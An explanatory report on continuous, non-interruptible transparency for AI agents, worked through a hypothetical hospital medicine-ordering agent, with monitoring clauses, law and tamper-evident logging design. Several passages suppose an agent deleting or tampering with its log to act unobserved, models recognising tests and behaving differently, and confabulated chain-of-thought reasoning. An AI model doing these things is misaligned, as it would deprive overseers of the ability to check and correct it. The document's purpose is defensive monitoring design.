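# Whether AI Systems Can Be Continuously Transparent About Their Internal State, Decisions and Known Failure Modes

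## What continuous, non-interruptible transparency would mean

Transparency, in artificial intelligence (AI), is the degree to which people can find out what a system is doing, how it came to do it and where it tends to go wrong. Ethical guidelines include it more often than any other principle. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth et al., 2021) cites a survey that found it in 73 of 84 sets of guidelines, but criticizes each set for defining it vaguely and in its own way. A stricter and more definite demand is that an AI system disclose its internal state, decision paths and known failure modes for as long as it runs, with nobody able to switch the disclosure off.

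Supporters of continuous transparency argue, as Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues do in *Loss of Oversight*, that safety increasingly depends on being able to audit AI systems, monitor them at work and investigate incidents afterwards. Doubters fear "explanation theater", a term that a research group at Massachusetts General Hospital uses in *The AI Black Box* for reasons that sound logical but do not reflect how the system decided. They also expect continuous transparency to weaken privacy and security, and to give readers more information than they can absorb.

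The Humanity Framework's *Transparency Guarantees*, the charter of a private open-source software project, closely matches the demand's wording in its headings "Continuous Observability" and "Non-Interruptible Transparency". The charter has no legal force, and the project is tiny. Its entry in a code directory, Ecosyste.ms' *HumanityOS*, showed ten stars (bookmarks from other users) and no forks (copies others make to work on). The charter is useful mainly because it specifies details that more authoritative documents leave open.

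Bodies with more standing ask for parts of the same thing. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, drafted P7001 as a standard for testable transparency. Winfield and colleagues report that the draft defined explainability as the extent to which non-experts can access a system's "internal state and decision-making processes". In the published version, IEEE adopted the principle that people should always be able to understand why and how a system behaved as it did. Campaigners ask for less in the Future of Life Institute's *Pro Human AI Declaration*: when a system has caused harm, people should be able to find out why. Legislators have mostly set narrower duties, such as the logging that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

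### How a language model and an agent work

The systems at issue mostly run on large language models, programs that produce text one piece at a time. The software splits the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width. Each list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and transforms the result, using parameters (also called weights) that the developer fixed during training. The intermediate numbers the layers compute are called activations. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token.

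A model's weights stay the same between runs. Each run produces its own activations, which the software discards unless someone has arranged to save them.

An agent puts such a model in a loop. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, define it as a system that works over many steps, keeps a persistent state and interacts with tools or an environment. A tool might be a database query or an ordering form. In their notation, the agent at step *t* is in state *s*ₜ, which includes its working memory and whatever it has retrieved. It chooses an action *a*ₜ, receives an observation *o*ₜ, and updates:

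*a*ₜ ~ π(· | *s*ₜ), *s*ₜ₊₁ ← Update(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

Here π is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. A mistake that enters the state at one step is therefore part of the input to the next, and the agent may build on it for the rest of the task.

"State" refers to the agent's memory in one of these accounts and to the model's activations in the other. The memory is largely text that a person could read, while the activations are unlabelled numbers. From here on, "internal state" includes both.

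An ordinary software log records a system's inputs and outputs, with the time of each. P7001's levels for accident investigators show how much more a log can include. At level 2, a robot keeps a time-stamped record of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs. Level 3 adds its high-level decisions, and level 4 adds the reasons for them. Winfield and colleagues note that recording these reasons would require access to the control system's internal processes.

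A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before an answer or an action, generated token by token like the rest of its output. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper from researchers at several AI companies and institutes, recommends monitoring this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but concedes that some misbehaviour will go undetected and that such monitoring may not remain possible. The text may also lack faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually caused the output. The AI Safety Book's *Monitoring* chapter says that models can "confabulate", giving plausible reasons that do not match their internal process. A log can store the chain of thought in order with the inputs, tool calls and results, and this full record is called the agent's trace.

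### A medicine-ordering agent

The running example is an agent that reorders medicines for a hospital group by checking stock, comparing it with expected use, and placing orders with suppliers. The figures below are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic and don't describe any real hospital or product.

| Quantity | Assumed figure |
|---|---|
| Tasks a day | 1,000 |
| Steps in a task | 50 |
| Steps a day | 50,000 |
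| Tokens the model generates in a step | 2,000 |
| Tokens a day | 100 million |
| Parameters in the model | 70 billion |
| Layers | 80 |
| Width | 8,192 |
| Tasks that contain one harmful wrong step | 1 in 1,000 |

If the agent works around the clock, it takes one of its 50,000 daily steps about every 1.7 seconds, and on average one of those 50,000 is harmful. If we count only one list of 8,192 activations for each of the model's 80 layers, the model computes 655,360 numbers per token, or about 1.3 billion for the tokens it generates in a single step. The true count is higher because each layer also computes intermediate values.

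Suppose the day's harmful step is misreading a stock figure. The agent checks the stock database for a ward's supply of a blood thinner, and the database returns 40. That figure counts single vials, but the agent reads it as boxes of ten, concludes that the ward has 400 vials, and places no order. A few days later the ward runs out.

Nothing crashed, and no alarm went off. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of work on robots and other autonomous machines, uses the term "silent failure" for cases where a system keeps running, as confident as before, while acting on an invalid picture of the world. That description fits the ordering agent well enough, even though the agent has no body.

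### Three objects

Internal state is the hardest of the three things to disclose in a useful form. The charter's companion document, the Humanity Accord's *Transparency Design Hooks*, requires a system to expose its "relevant internal variables" continuously, as "real state, not summaries". This is a sensible requirement for a conventional program, where a programmer gave each variable a name and a purpose, but a neural network's activations have neither. An operator who published all 655,360 numbers per token would satisfy the rule against summaries but break the same document's rule that non-experts must be able to read the disclosure. The document's remedy is layered presentation, with a plain account above the detail, but this works only if someone can say what the numbers represent.

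A decision path runs from the inputs, through what the system inferred and considered, to the action. Raza and colleagues would include the alternatives that the agent rejected. In the hospital case, the path across steps is short and easy to read: a query, the answer "40", a conclusion that there is enough stock, and no order. But there is also a path within the step, through 80 layers, that turned "40" into "400 vials". A trace records the steps, but it shows this conversion only to the extent that the chain of thought mentions it faithfully.

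A known failure mode is a documented way that a system goes wrong, together with the conditions that cause it, such as "misreads quantities when a database omits the unit". People mostly find these by testing the system and studying incidents. The list does not change from token to token, so disclosing it continuously means keeping it current and flagging when a listed condition arises. The Humanity Framework's *Minimum Transparency Checklist* has one item for documenting failure modes and another for making failure states visible when they occur. Disclosing every known failure mode would still not prevent the ward from running out if the agent confused vials with boxes and nobody had seen it do so before.

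### Two conditions

Transparency is continuous if the system discloses every step it takes while it runs, within a stated maximum delay. A person who types a question and reads the answer is present for the whole exchange, but an agent acts between human observations, as *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out. By the time anybody notices a problem, the decisions behind it may be long past. Disclosure on request is not enough. P7001's level 3 for end users is a "why did you just do that?" function, which helps only if someone thinks to use it, and nobody will use it for every step if the system takes 50,000 a day.

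The length of the delay matters as much as the coverage. With a delay of one hour, the ordering agent has taken about 2,080 more steps before anyone can see a given one. That may be soon enough to correct a missed order, but it would be far too late for an action that nobody can undo. For this reason, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies and researchers, says the need for real-time failure detection in agents depends on an action's stakes and how reversible it is. The Humanity documents go further and require pending actions to be visible before the system carries them out.

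Non-interruptible means that the system, its user and its operator cannot stop, pause or edit the disclosure without being detected. This is weaker than the charter's rule that no one may disable, bypass or rate-limit the disclosure at all. No rule can stop disks from filling up or networks from dropping, and the charter implicitly allows for such failures by requiring a system whose transparency fails to degrade safely or halt. Engineers call a system that stops in this situation fail-closed, and one that carries on fail-open.

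An unbroken stream of information can still be inadequate. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots, lists five ways a runtime monitor can fail: incomplete coverage, stale information, incorrect thresholds, service interruption and alert overload. A ban on interruption directly addresses only service interruption. The hospital's dashboard could run all year without a gap and still show stock figures from the day before.

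### Four things that people call transparency

Even when the objects and conditions are fixed, people who agree that a system should be "transparent" can want different things. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) notes that the word has no agreed definition. Four recurring meanings are access to data, a stored record, an explanation, and a reader's understanding. A system can provide any one of these without the next, as the example of the blood-thinner order illustrates.

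Transparency can mean access to the model itself. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey, uses "transparent" for models whose developers disclose the architecture and parameters, and contrasts them with closed models that outsiders cannot inspect. By contrast, the OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* says that transparency does not generally extend to source code or proprietary datasets, which may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome. If the hospital group runs an open model on its own machines, its engineers can inspect all 70 billion parameters. But the weights are the same before and after a mistake, so the engineers have no record of what happened unless someone saved the task.

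Suppose the group did save the task, including the activations. The log shows the query, the answer "40" and the absence of an order. It also holds more than a billion numbers for the step in question, but none is labelled "wrong unit", so the record is complete but contains no explanation. *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* (2023) explains that people cannot take in so many parameters and interactions, so any explanation they can follow has to be simplified, which makes it less accurate. The drafters of P7001 faced the same difficulty and disagreed over whether a bare log was enough or whether the system should put it in context, which would add the system's own interpretation and could introduce errors. Winfield and colleagues leave open whether a neural network counts as transparent if people can inspect every part of it and still not understand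 how it behaves.

A supplier can also explain a closed system without giving access to it. It may send the hospital a paragraph about each order, but the hospital has no means of checking it. Busuioc et al. (2023), in *Reclaiming transparency*, object to substituting explanation for access because the provider decides what outsiders see and nobody outside verifies the account. Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Raza and colleagues use "interpretability" for insight into a model's internal mechanisms, mainly for developers and auditors, whereas *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* uses it for the end user's understanding of the system's principles.

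An accurate explanation helps only if the reader understands it. The agent might attach a faithful note to its decision: "Pack factor 10 applied; reorder point not reached." The note gives the actual cause of the error, and a developer who knows that this ward counts single vials would spot the fault at once. A pharmacist who doesn't know the term "pack factor" would read on to the next item. Finding out whether an explanation works requires testing it on the people who will use it. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (2025), a scheme for grading how trustworthy AI systems are, requires such testing for its top transparency level. The hospital could easily run the test by showing the note to twenty pharmacists and counting how many stop the task.

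## Writing the requirement so that it can be tested

Suppose the hospital group's contract requires the ordering agent to "be transparent about its internal state", and two suppliers bid. One streams all 655,360 activations per token to a server. The other provides a green light labelled "normal". An inspector has no grounds for failing either, because the contract doesn't specify which part of the state matters, how often the supplier must disclose it, or what anyone must do when it looks wrong.

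A requirement is testable if two inspectors, working separately from the same evidence, would reach the same verdict. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* offers a format that comes close to meeting this standard. For each monitored condition, the developer specifies the assumption or constraint at stake, the signal and its update rate, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the event. The paper is about robots, but every item on the list can also be specified for AI systems without bodies.

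A requirement for continuous disclosure needs two more fields. One is the recipient, since a signal that reaches the wrong person is no more useful than a lost one. The other is the tolerated gap, or how much disclosure can go missing before the system is in breach.

### Three clauses for the ordering agent

The clauses below use all seven fields. Like the earlier figures for the agent, the numbers are assumptions.

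| Field | Unit clause | Record clause | Probe clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property watched | Every stock figure the agent relies on has a unit | Every step reaches the record, in order | The model is not guessing the pack size |
| Signal and update rate | Quantity and unit, copied from the database at every stock query | A serial number on every step; an "still running" message every 10 seconds | A probe score each time the agent reads a stock figure |
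| Threshold | Unit missing, or different from the one in the agent's conclusion | A missing number, or 30 seconds without a message | A score that only 1% of correct readings exceed, but at least 80% of misreadings do |
| Response and deadline | Software holds the task within 5 seconds; a pharmacist settles the unit within 4 hours | Software blocks orders and task closures within 5 seconds; an engineer responds within 15 minutes; staff order by hand after 2 hours | Software holds the task within 5 seconds; a nurse counts the shelf within 8 hours |
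| Person responsible | Duty pharmacist | On-call engineer | Nurse in charge of the ward |
| Recipient | Duty pharmacist | Engineer at once; auditor monthly | Supplier's developers; the ward only when it must count |
| Tolerated gap | None: a task with no unit entry cannot close | 30 seconds at a time, 10 minutes a month | 20 unscored readings a day; beyond that, software holds every task that reads stock |

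The unit clause covers the mistake that left the ward without its blood thinner. The database returned 40 with no unit, so the software would have held the task, and the pharmacist would have had four hours to discover that 40 meant vials. The clause holds the whole task because the harmful decision was to buy nothing, which left no order to hold. Suppose the database omits the unit in 20 of the day's 1,000 tasks, and a pharmacist needs three minutes to settle each one. The clause then takes up an hour of a pharmacist's time a day, mostly to confirm that the agent was right.

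The record clause requires monitoring of the disclosure itself. The agent takes about 1.5 million steps in a month, which is about 17 in 30 seconds and 350 in ten minutes. When the messages stop, the agent can still place orders for up to 35 seconds, because the threshold is 30 seconds and the software has another 5 to react. After that it can keep reading the database, but it can't place an order or close a task. Apart from those first seconds, the clause is fail-closed for anything with consequences. Stopping can also be dangerous. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the example of a robot that is supporting a person, for which an immediate stop may be unsafe. An ordering agent that stayed stopped for a week would leave the shelves empty, so the clause has staff take over after two hours.

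Only the probe clause uses the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one named property from them, in this case whether the model is guessing the pack size. If the agent reads 2,000 stock figures a day, nearly all of them correctly, a 1% false-alarm rate means nurses will count about 20 shelves unnecessarily, which takes 100 minutes at five minutes a shelf. The 80% figure is just as important, because without it a supplier could comply by using a random number generator that raised an alarm for one reading in a hundred. Nobody has shown that a probe for this property would work, but the clause lets the hospital find out before it signs.

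An inspector can test all three clauses without understanding the model:

- For the unit clause, feed the agent 100 database replies with the unit removed and count how many tasks the software holds.
- For the record clause, unplug the logging server and check that orders stop within 35 seconds.
- For the probe clause, replay stock readings whose correct answers are known and count the alarms on right and wrong ones.

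Even if the software holds all 100 test tasks, its true failure rate could be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. With *n* tests and no failures, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. The inspector would therefore need about 3,000 tests without a failure to support a claim that the hold fails less than once in 1,000 times. That claim would apply only to conditions that resemble the tests.

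Fixed thresholds can also miss a slow decline. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends watching for trends such as repeated replanning or more frequent human intervention, which can show that safety margins are shrinking even when no single event counts as a failure. If holds under the unit clause rose from 20 a day to 60, each one would look ordinary, but a weekly limit on the total would catch the change.

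Supporters of the original demand could fairly object that this rewriting narrows it. The Humanity Accord calls for a system to expose all its relevant internal variables, whereas these clauses cover only a few properties that somebody thought to worry about. They do not cover failures that nobody anticipated. Storing the full trace alongside the live signals partly addresses this, because investigators can later search the trace for things that nobody was watching, but it would not have warned the ward.

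### Choosing the deadlines

A deadline is short enough if detection and response are both finished before the harm becomes irreversible. A four-hour deadline is short enough when a ward has several days of stock left, but software has to hold a bank transfer before the money leaves.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* bases an agent's need for fast failure detection on the stakes of its tasks, the reversibility of its actions and its "affordances", or what its design enables it to do. The report rates tasks that affect health as high-stakes and scheduling as low-stakes. It classes payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible. An agent that picks its own tools, plans at length and remembers earlier sessions has wide affordances, and its failures are more likely to be subtle or to cascade. Partnership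 on AI therefore recommends layers of checks before an action, during it and across steps.

By these criteria, the ordering agent is high-stakes. Its orders are partly reversible, since a supplier may accept a cancellation until the goods leave the warehouse. The hospital can reduce the agent's affordances by giving it a fixed set of tools and clearing its memory after every task, which may be cheaper than monitoring an agent with more freedom. However, the report's examples of irreversibility are all actions, and the blood-thinner failure was an omission, which is easy to correct only for the first few days.

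The same framework gives reasons not to require the fastest disclosure from every system. An agent that drafts staff newsletters, for example, doesn't need someone on call to respond to problems. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm the people it is meant to help.

### What each recipient needs

The operator's staff need enough information to act. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists what a person taking over from a machine should learn: the current state, the hazard, the active task, the system's limitations, the available actions and the time remaining. The pharmacist's message about the blood thinner might read: "Ward 7 shows 40 with no unit. If these are single vials, stock runs out in three days. Confirm the unit by 4 p.m. or order now." The paper also says the system should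 record whether the recipient took control, because otherwise each side may assume the other is dealing with the problem.

A developer has to reproduce the mistake, which takes far more detail: the model and software versions, the exact database reply, the full trace, the probe score and the activations for that step, if anyone saved them. The developer doesn't need patients' names, so the hospital should remove them before sending the file.

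The auditor checks whether the clauses worked over several months. Counts of gaps, tasks the software held and deadlines staff missed are more useful for this than individual steps. The auditor also needs to know who approved any change to a threshold and how heavily the hospital used the agent. A month without a recorded misreading means little if the agent handled only 300 tasks, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* cautions that an absence of recorded harm can reflect limited use, incomplete reporting or chance. Auditors inside an AI company have to start before a model is released, because it can already cause harm through internal misuse, theft or its own autonomous actions, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025).

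A patient whose treatment was delayed needs to know afterwards what happened, what part the AI played and who is accountable. A live feed would not help with that and could expose other patients' information. For some high-risk decisions, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives the people affected a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

### What existing rules require

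Most of the AI Act's relevant duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to automatically record events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring its use, throughout its lifetime. The Act sets minimum contents for these logs only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider (the company that supplies the system) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Neither article sets a deadline for reading them.

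Article 13 covers known failure modes by requiring instructions for use that state the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, following a written plan. Neither the instructions nor the monitoring would alert a pharmacist at the moment when the database omits a unit.

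Article 14 comes closest to requiring live transparency. It requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, which includes detecting anomalies, overriding its output and stopping it. Under Article 26 the deployer must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it. Overseers need some live information to do this work, but the Act doesn't specify an update rate, an alarm threshold or a tolerated gap, and it doesn't require anyone to disclose activations.

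The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Even then, the duties probably won't cover the ordering agent, because Annex III doesn't list stock control and software that only reorders supplies is unlikely to count as a medical device. A hospital that wanted the three clauses would have to put them in its contract.

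California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, regulates companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By the common estimate of six operations per parameter per training token, a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 240 trillion tokens to pass that threshold, so the law probably doesn't cover the agent's model.

Developers covered by SB 53 must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Reporting on internal use matters because developers can use a model internally well before the release report is due. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien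 and colleagues, gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its public announcement.

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The ordering agent would take 750,000 steps in 15 days. The law counts a failure of transparency as an incident in itself when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. But the developer reports the deception only after discovering it, and the law doesn't prescribe the monitoring that would reveal it.

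IEEE 7001-2021, the published form of P7001, is a voluntary standard that grades transparency separately for different audiences, including users, the public, safety certifiers and accident investigators. In the draft that Winfield and colleagues describe, the levels run from 0 (no transparency) to 5, and the top level for users is a continuous explanation of the system's behaviour, adapted to what the user needs to know. A buyer can specify a level for each audience, and an assessor can then check whether the system reaches it.

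Existing law mostly requires event logs, documents and periodic reports, with Article 14 as a partial exception. The IEEE standard goes further, since its highest level for users requires a continuous explanation of the system's behaviour. But a supplier could provide that explanation without exposing any activations.

### Guidance that comes closer

Some voluntary guidance is closer to the record clause than the law is. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies (the standards body NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published ten practices for handling incidents while training and evaluating highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the practices can also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that they call for shutdown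 policies for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it, and for operators to check that monitors and logging work before restarting an agent, which amounts to fail-closed disclosure, though not under that name.

OpenAI has proposed something similar for its own industry. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines from September 2026 that recommend live monitoring during training, with a priority alert that contacts an on-call person and automatically pauses the affected run. These guidelines specify a signal, a response and a person, but the article mentions no threshold or deadline. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now monitors its frontier models across "most internal and external deployment settings", including every internal deployment that uses tools. "Most" would not be an adequate definition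 of a tolerated gap, because an outsider can't tell which settings it leaves out.

The UK government has had a voluntary code on AI cybersecurity since early 2025. *UK Announces 'World-First' Cyber Code of Practice for Companies Developing AI* (Jackson, 2025) lists continuous analysis of system logs among the code's recommendations. More specific guidance may follow from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, AISI said it wanted to help develop best practice that could later inform formal standards, and was not seeking to mandate requirements.

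De Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which the government released on 30 November, made AISI's plans more concrete. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reported that the institute intended to present draft voluntary standards "in the coming weeks", covering risk management, the monitoring of frontier models and the transparency of automated research. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office promised details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

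AISI does not appear to have published the drafts by 3 December 2026. Developers could in any case ignore voluntary standards. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, similarly complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that an earlier set of government plans contained "no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

### Obstacles to monitoring deployed systems

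Even a willing hospital would find some of the seven fields hard to fill in. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) catalogues difficulties that practitioners and researchers described in three workshops and 87 papers. The catalogue is qualitative, so it can't show which obstacle is the most common or the most serious.

Several of the obstacles would affect the sample clauses. Practitioners said that companies share too little information about data, model components and incidents. If the supplier refuses access to the activations, the hospital can't carry out the probe clause. Logging across distributed infrastructure is also difficult. The ordering agent might use a database in the hospital, a model in a cloud data centre and an ordering system at a wholesaler, and the record clause works only if all three keep the same serial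 numbers.

The report also lists detecting drift, a gradual change in a system's behaviour or in the data it receives. A probe threshold that produced 1% false alarms in testing could produce 5% after the supplier updates the model, and the nurses would then be counting 100 shelves a day. Deceptive behaviour is even harder to deal with. Rao and colleagues cite findings that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use. If the agent recognised the inspector's 100 database replies as a test, its results might not predict its behaviour on the wards.

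Other obstacles are organisational. Participants had trouble hiring people with the right skills and expanding monitoring as quickly as the systems it covers. Incentives and workplace culture were also obstacles. The three sample clauses require a pharmacist, an engineer and a nurse to be available whenever the agent is running, which means nights and weekends.

Rao and colleagues group the unsettled questions about monitoring under who should monitor, what, when, why and how. These questions include how often to monitor, how to limit the burden on users, and how to balance automated and human checks. A drafter using the clause format has to make much the same decisions. The hospital could set the record clause's tolerated gap at 30 seconds or 30 minutes, but would have to justify either figure from its own knowledge of how quickly a ward runs out of medicine.

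## Keeping a record that cannot be switched off

The record clause requires a log that receives every step in order and a response within seconds if recording stops. This takes a recorder outside the agent's control, storage that reveals any edit, a regular signal that recording continues, and a mechanism that acts when the signal stops. All four are ordinary engineering and don't require understanding the model.

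### Capturing steps outside the agent

The easiest way to log an agent is to have its own program write an entry after each step. But if the program crashes just after placing an order, the log will have no entry for that order. An agent with a command line might also delete its own log while clearing disk space, without meaning to hide anything. If an agent did try to evade monitoring, it could use the same access to do so.

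A safer design sends all of the agent's traffic through a gateway, a separate program on a separate machine. The gateway copies each message into the record before passing it on to the model, the stock database or the wholesaler. The agent has no password for the record, the database or the wholesaler. The gateway adds the database and wholesaler passwords itself, so any call that goes around the gateway fails.

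Writing the entry before forwarding the message ensures that a crash can't leave an order with no entry. A crash can still leave an entry for an order that was never sent, but an engineer can resolve that. A second entry records the reply.

The gateway captures only what passes through it. If the agent runs a script on its own machine, that machine's operating system has to record it. Activations never leave the supplier's servers during normal use, so only the supplier can save them.

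### Storage that exposes edits

Append-only storage accepts new entries but doesn't allow old ones to be changed or deleted before a set date. Cloud companies sell it as "write once, read many" storage. The hospital should keep it in an account whose administrators don't also run the agent, because whoever owns the storage can usually find a way to replace its contents.

Hash chaining makes such a replacement detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing the text changes the fingerprint. In a chain, each fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

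*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *entry*ᵢ)

As a toy example, suppose the chain starts from 5, and the function multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. Someone later changes the agent's conclusion from 400 to 40 to hide the misreading.

| Entry | Number | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database reply | 40 | 5 × 7 + 40 = 75 | 75 |
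| Agent's conclusion | 400, changed to 40 | 75 × 7 + 400 = 925 | 75 × 7 + 40 = 565 |
| Vials ordered | 0 | 925 × 7 + 0 = 6,475, so 475 | 565 × 7 + 0 = 3,955, so 955 |

An inspector who recalculates the chain gets a fingerprint of 565 for the second entry, where the log has 925. If the forger also replaces that fingerprint, the third one no longer matches. To hide the change, the forger has to rewrite every fingerprint from that point to the end of the log.

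The toy function is easy to defeat, since 1,400 gives the same last three digits as 400. Nobody has found two inputs that produce the same fingerprint under SHA-256, a common real function. But a forger who controls the whole log could still recalculate the entire chain. The gateway can limit this by sending the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every minute. A forger can then rewrite at most the last minute of the log undetected, or about 35 of the agent's steps. The auditor can also use its copy to detect whether someone has cut off the end of the log, which would leave a shorter but still valid chain.

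A chain proves that nobody has changed an entry since the gateway wrote it, but an entry that was incorrect when written, such as the database's unlabelled "40", would still pass every check.

### Noticing silence

A gap in the serial numbers shows that an entry is missing, but only once the next entry arrives. If recording stops altogether, no next entry arrives, and the log looks the same as if the agent were idle. This is why the record clause requires a message, called a heartbeat, every 10 seconds.

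The storage system should send the heartbeat, with the latest serial number and fingerprint. Otherwise, a recorder with a full disk could keep sending "still running" signals while saving nothing.

A watchdog is a separate program that waits for the heartbeat. Each time a heartbeat arrives, the watchdog can issue the gateway a new permit that expires after 30 seconds, and the gateway releases orders only while it holds a valid permit. If the recorder, the watchdog or the connection between them fails, the permit runs out and ordering stops. This is safer than having the watchdog send a stop command when the heartbeat fails, because the command won't arrive if the watchdog has crashed too or the network is down.

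The 30-second threshold is a compromise. If the network loses 1% of the 8,640 daily heartbeats at random, a watchdog that reacted to a single missing message would stop the agent about 86 times a day. Waiting for three missing in a row, which takes 30 seconds, would reduce that to about once in four months. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so the hospital should expect more false stops.

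### Flight recorders and the ethical black box

The best-known record of this kind is an airliner's flight data recorder, which keeps at least the last 25 hours of readings such as altitude, airspeed and the positions of the controls, in a case built to survive a crash. In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots and other autonomous systems, the "ethical black box". It would continuously record sensor data and relevant internal status, so that accident investigators could establish what a robot did and why.

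The ordering agent can also have a separate recorder that captures continuously, but a 25-hour loop would not have helped the ward. After a crash, everyone knows to check the recorder at once. The ward ran out of blood thinner days after the misreading, and by then so short a loop would have overwritten the record of it.

The contents also differ, because engineers chose each quantity on a flight recorder and know what it means, which nobody can say of a list of 8,192 activations. An agent with broad access to a computer system might also be able to tamper with its record, which an aircraft cannot do. Finally, the flight recorder is fail-open in the terms used here, since an aircraft whose recorder fails in the air cannot stop and so continues to its destination.

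### Stopping or carrying on

If the hospital's record works 99.9% of the time, it is missing for about 8.8 hours a year, or on average for 50 of the agent's 50,000 daily steps. Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, gives a simple formula for the completeness of a record, which he calls temporal continuity:

TC = 1 − (total length of the gaps) / (length of the period)

The record clause allows 10 minutes of gaps a month, which is a TC of about 99.98%. A recorder with 99.9% availability would be down for about 44 minutes a month and would fail the clause. The formula treats all gaps alike, even though 50 consecutive missing steps could leave a whole task unrecorded, while 50 scattered over a day are only a nuisance.

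Gaps also add up across systems. If the hospital's database, the supplier's model and the wholesaler each have a log that works 99.9% of the time, and the logs fail independently, all three work at once only 99.7% of the time. About 150 steps a day would lack part of their record. A second recorder for each log would help a great deal if the two failed independently, but they often share a power supply, a network or a faulty software update. Even a well-protected recorder can lose power in the emergency it is meant to record. Both recorders on a Jeju Air flight stopped about four minutes before the aircraft crashed in South Korea in December 2024.

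The ordering agent completes about 42 tasks an hour, so under a fail-closed rule 8.8 hours of downtime would delay about 365 tasks a year. If the downtime came a few minutes at a time, wards with several days of stock would not notice. In a single outage, staff would take over after two hours and do about 280 tasks by hand, which is 23 hours of work at five minutes each. Urgent orders would need a route that bypasses the agent from the start, and staff would need to rehearse it beforehand.

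A fail-open agent would complete the same 365 tasks a year without a record. At one harmful step per 1,000 tasks, about one harmful step would go unrecorded every three years. A record wouldn't have prevented that step, but it would have made the cause easier to find. On these figures, stopping for every accidental outage does the hospital more harm than good.

The case for stopping the agent is much stronger when outages are deliberate. If the agent keeps its powers when the log goes down, a dishonest employee, an intruder or the agent itself can disable the log to act unobserved. A fail-closed rule removes that advantage, but it also lets anyone who can disable the log stop the hospital's orders.

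A local buffer, which is a disk beside the gateway that holds entries until the main store is reachable again, avoids much of this dilemma. A week of the agent's generated text is only 2.8 GB, so space is not a problem. The contract could require that an entry be on the local disk before any order leaves and reach the main store within four hours. Orders would continue through an ordinary network failure and stop only if the buffer also failed or the four hours ran out.

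The buffer suits the ordering agent because the hospital can usually still cancel a recent order. It would not suit an agent that makes payments, because remote monitors would learn of a wrong payment hours too late. Remote monitors also receive no data during the outage, so any check that must be immediate, such as the unit check, has to run inside the hospital.

### What to store

At 4 bytes a token, the 100 million tokens the agent writes each day take up 0.4 GB. Its inputs can take up much more, because the software typically gives the model the full history of the task at every step. If the gateway saved that whole history each time, the copies of the agent's own earlier text alone would take up nearly 10 GB a day. The gateway can avoid this repetition by saving only what is new at each step, with a pointer to the rest.

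Storing the activations takes about 1.3 MB a token, more than 300,000 times the size of the text, assuming one list of numbers for each of the 80 layers and 2 bytes a number.

| What the hospital keeps | Per day | Over 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| All generated text | 0.4 GB | 72 GB |
| Activations for every generated token | 131 TB | 24 PB |
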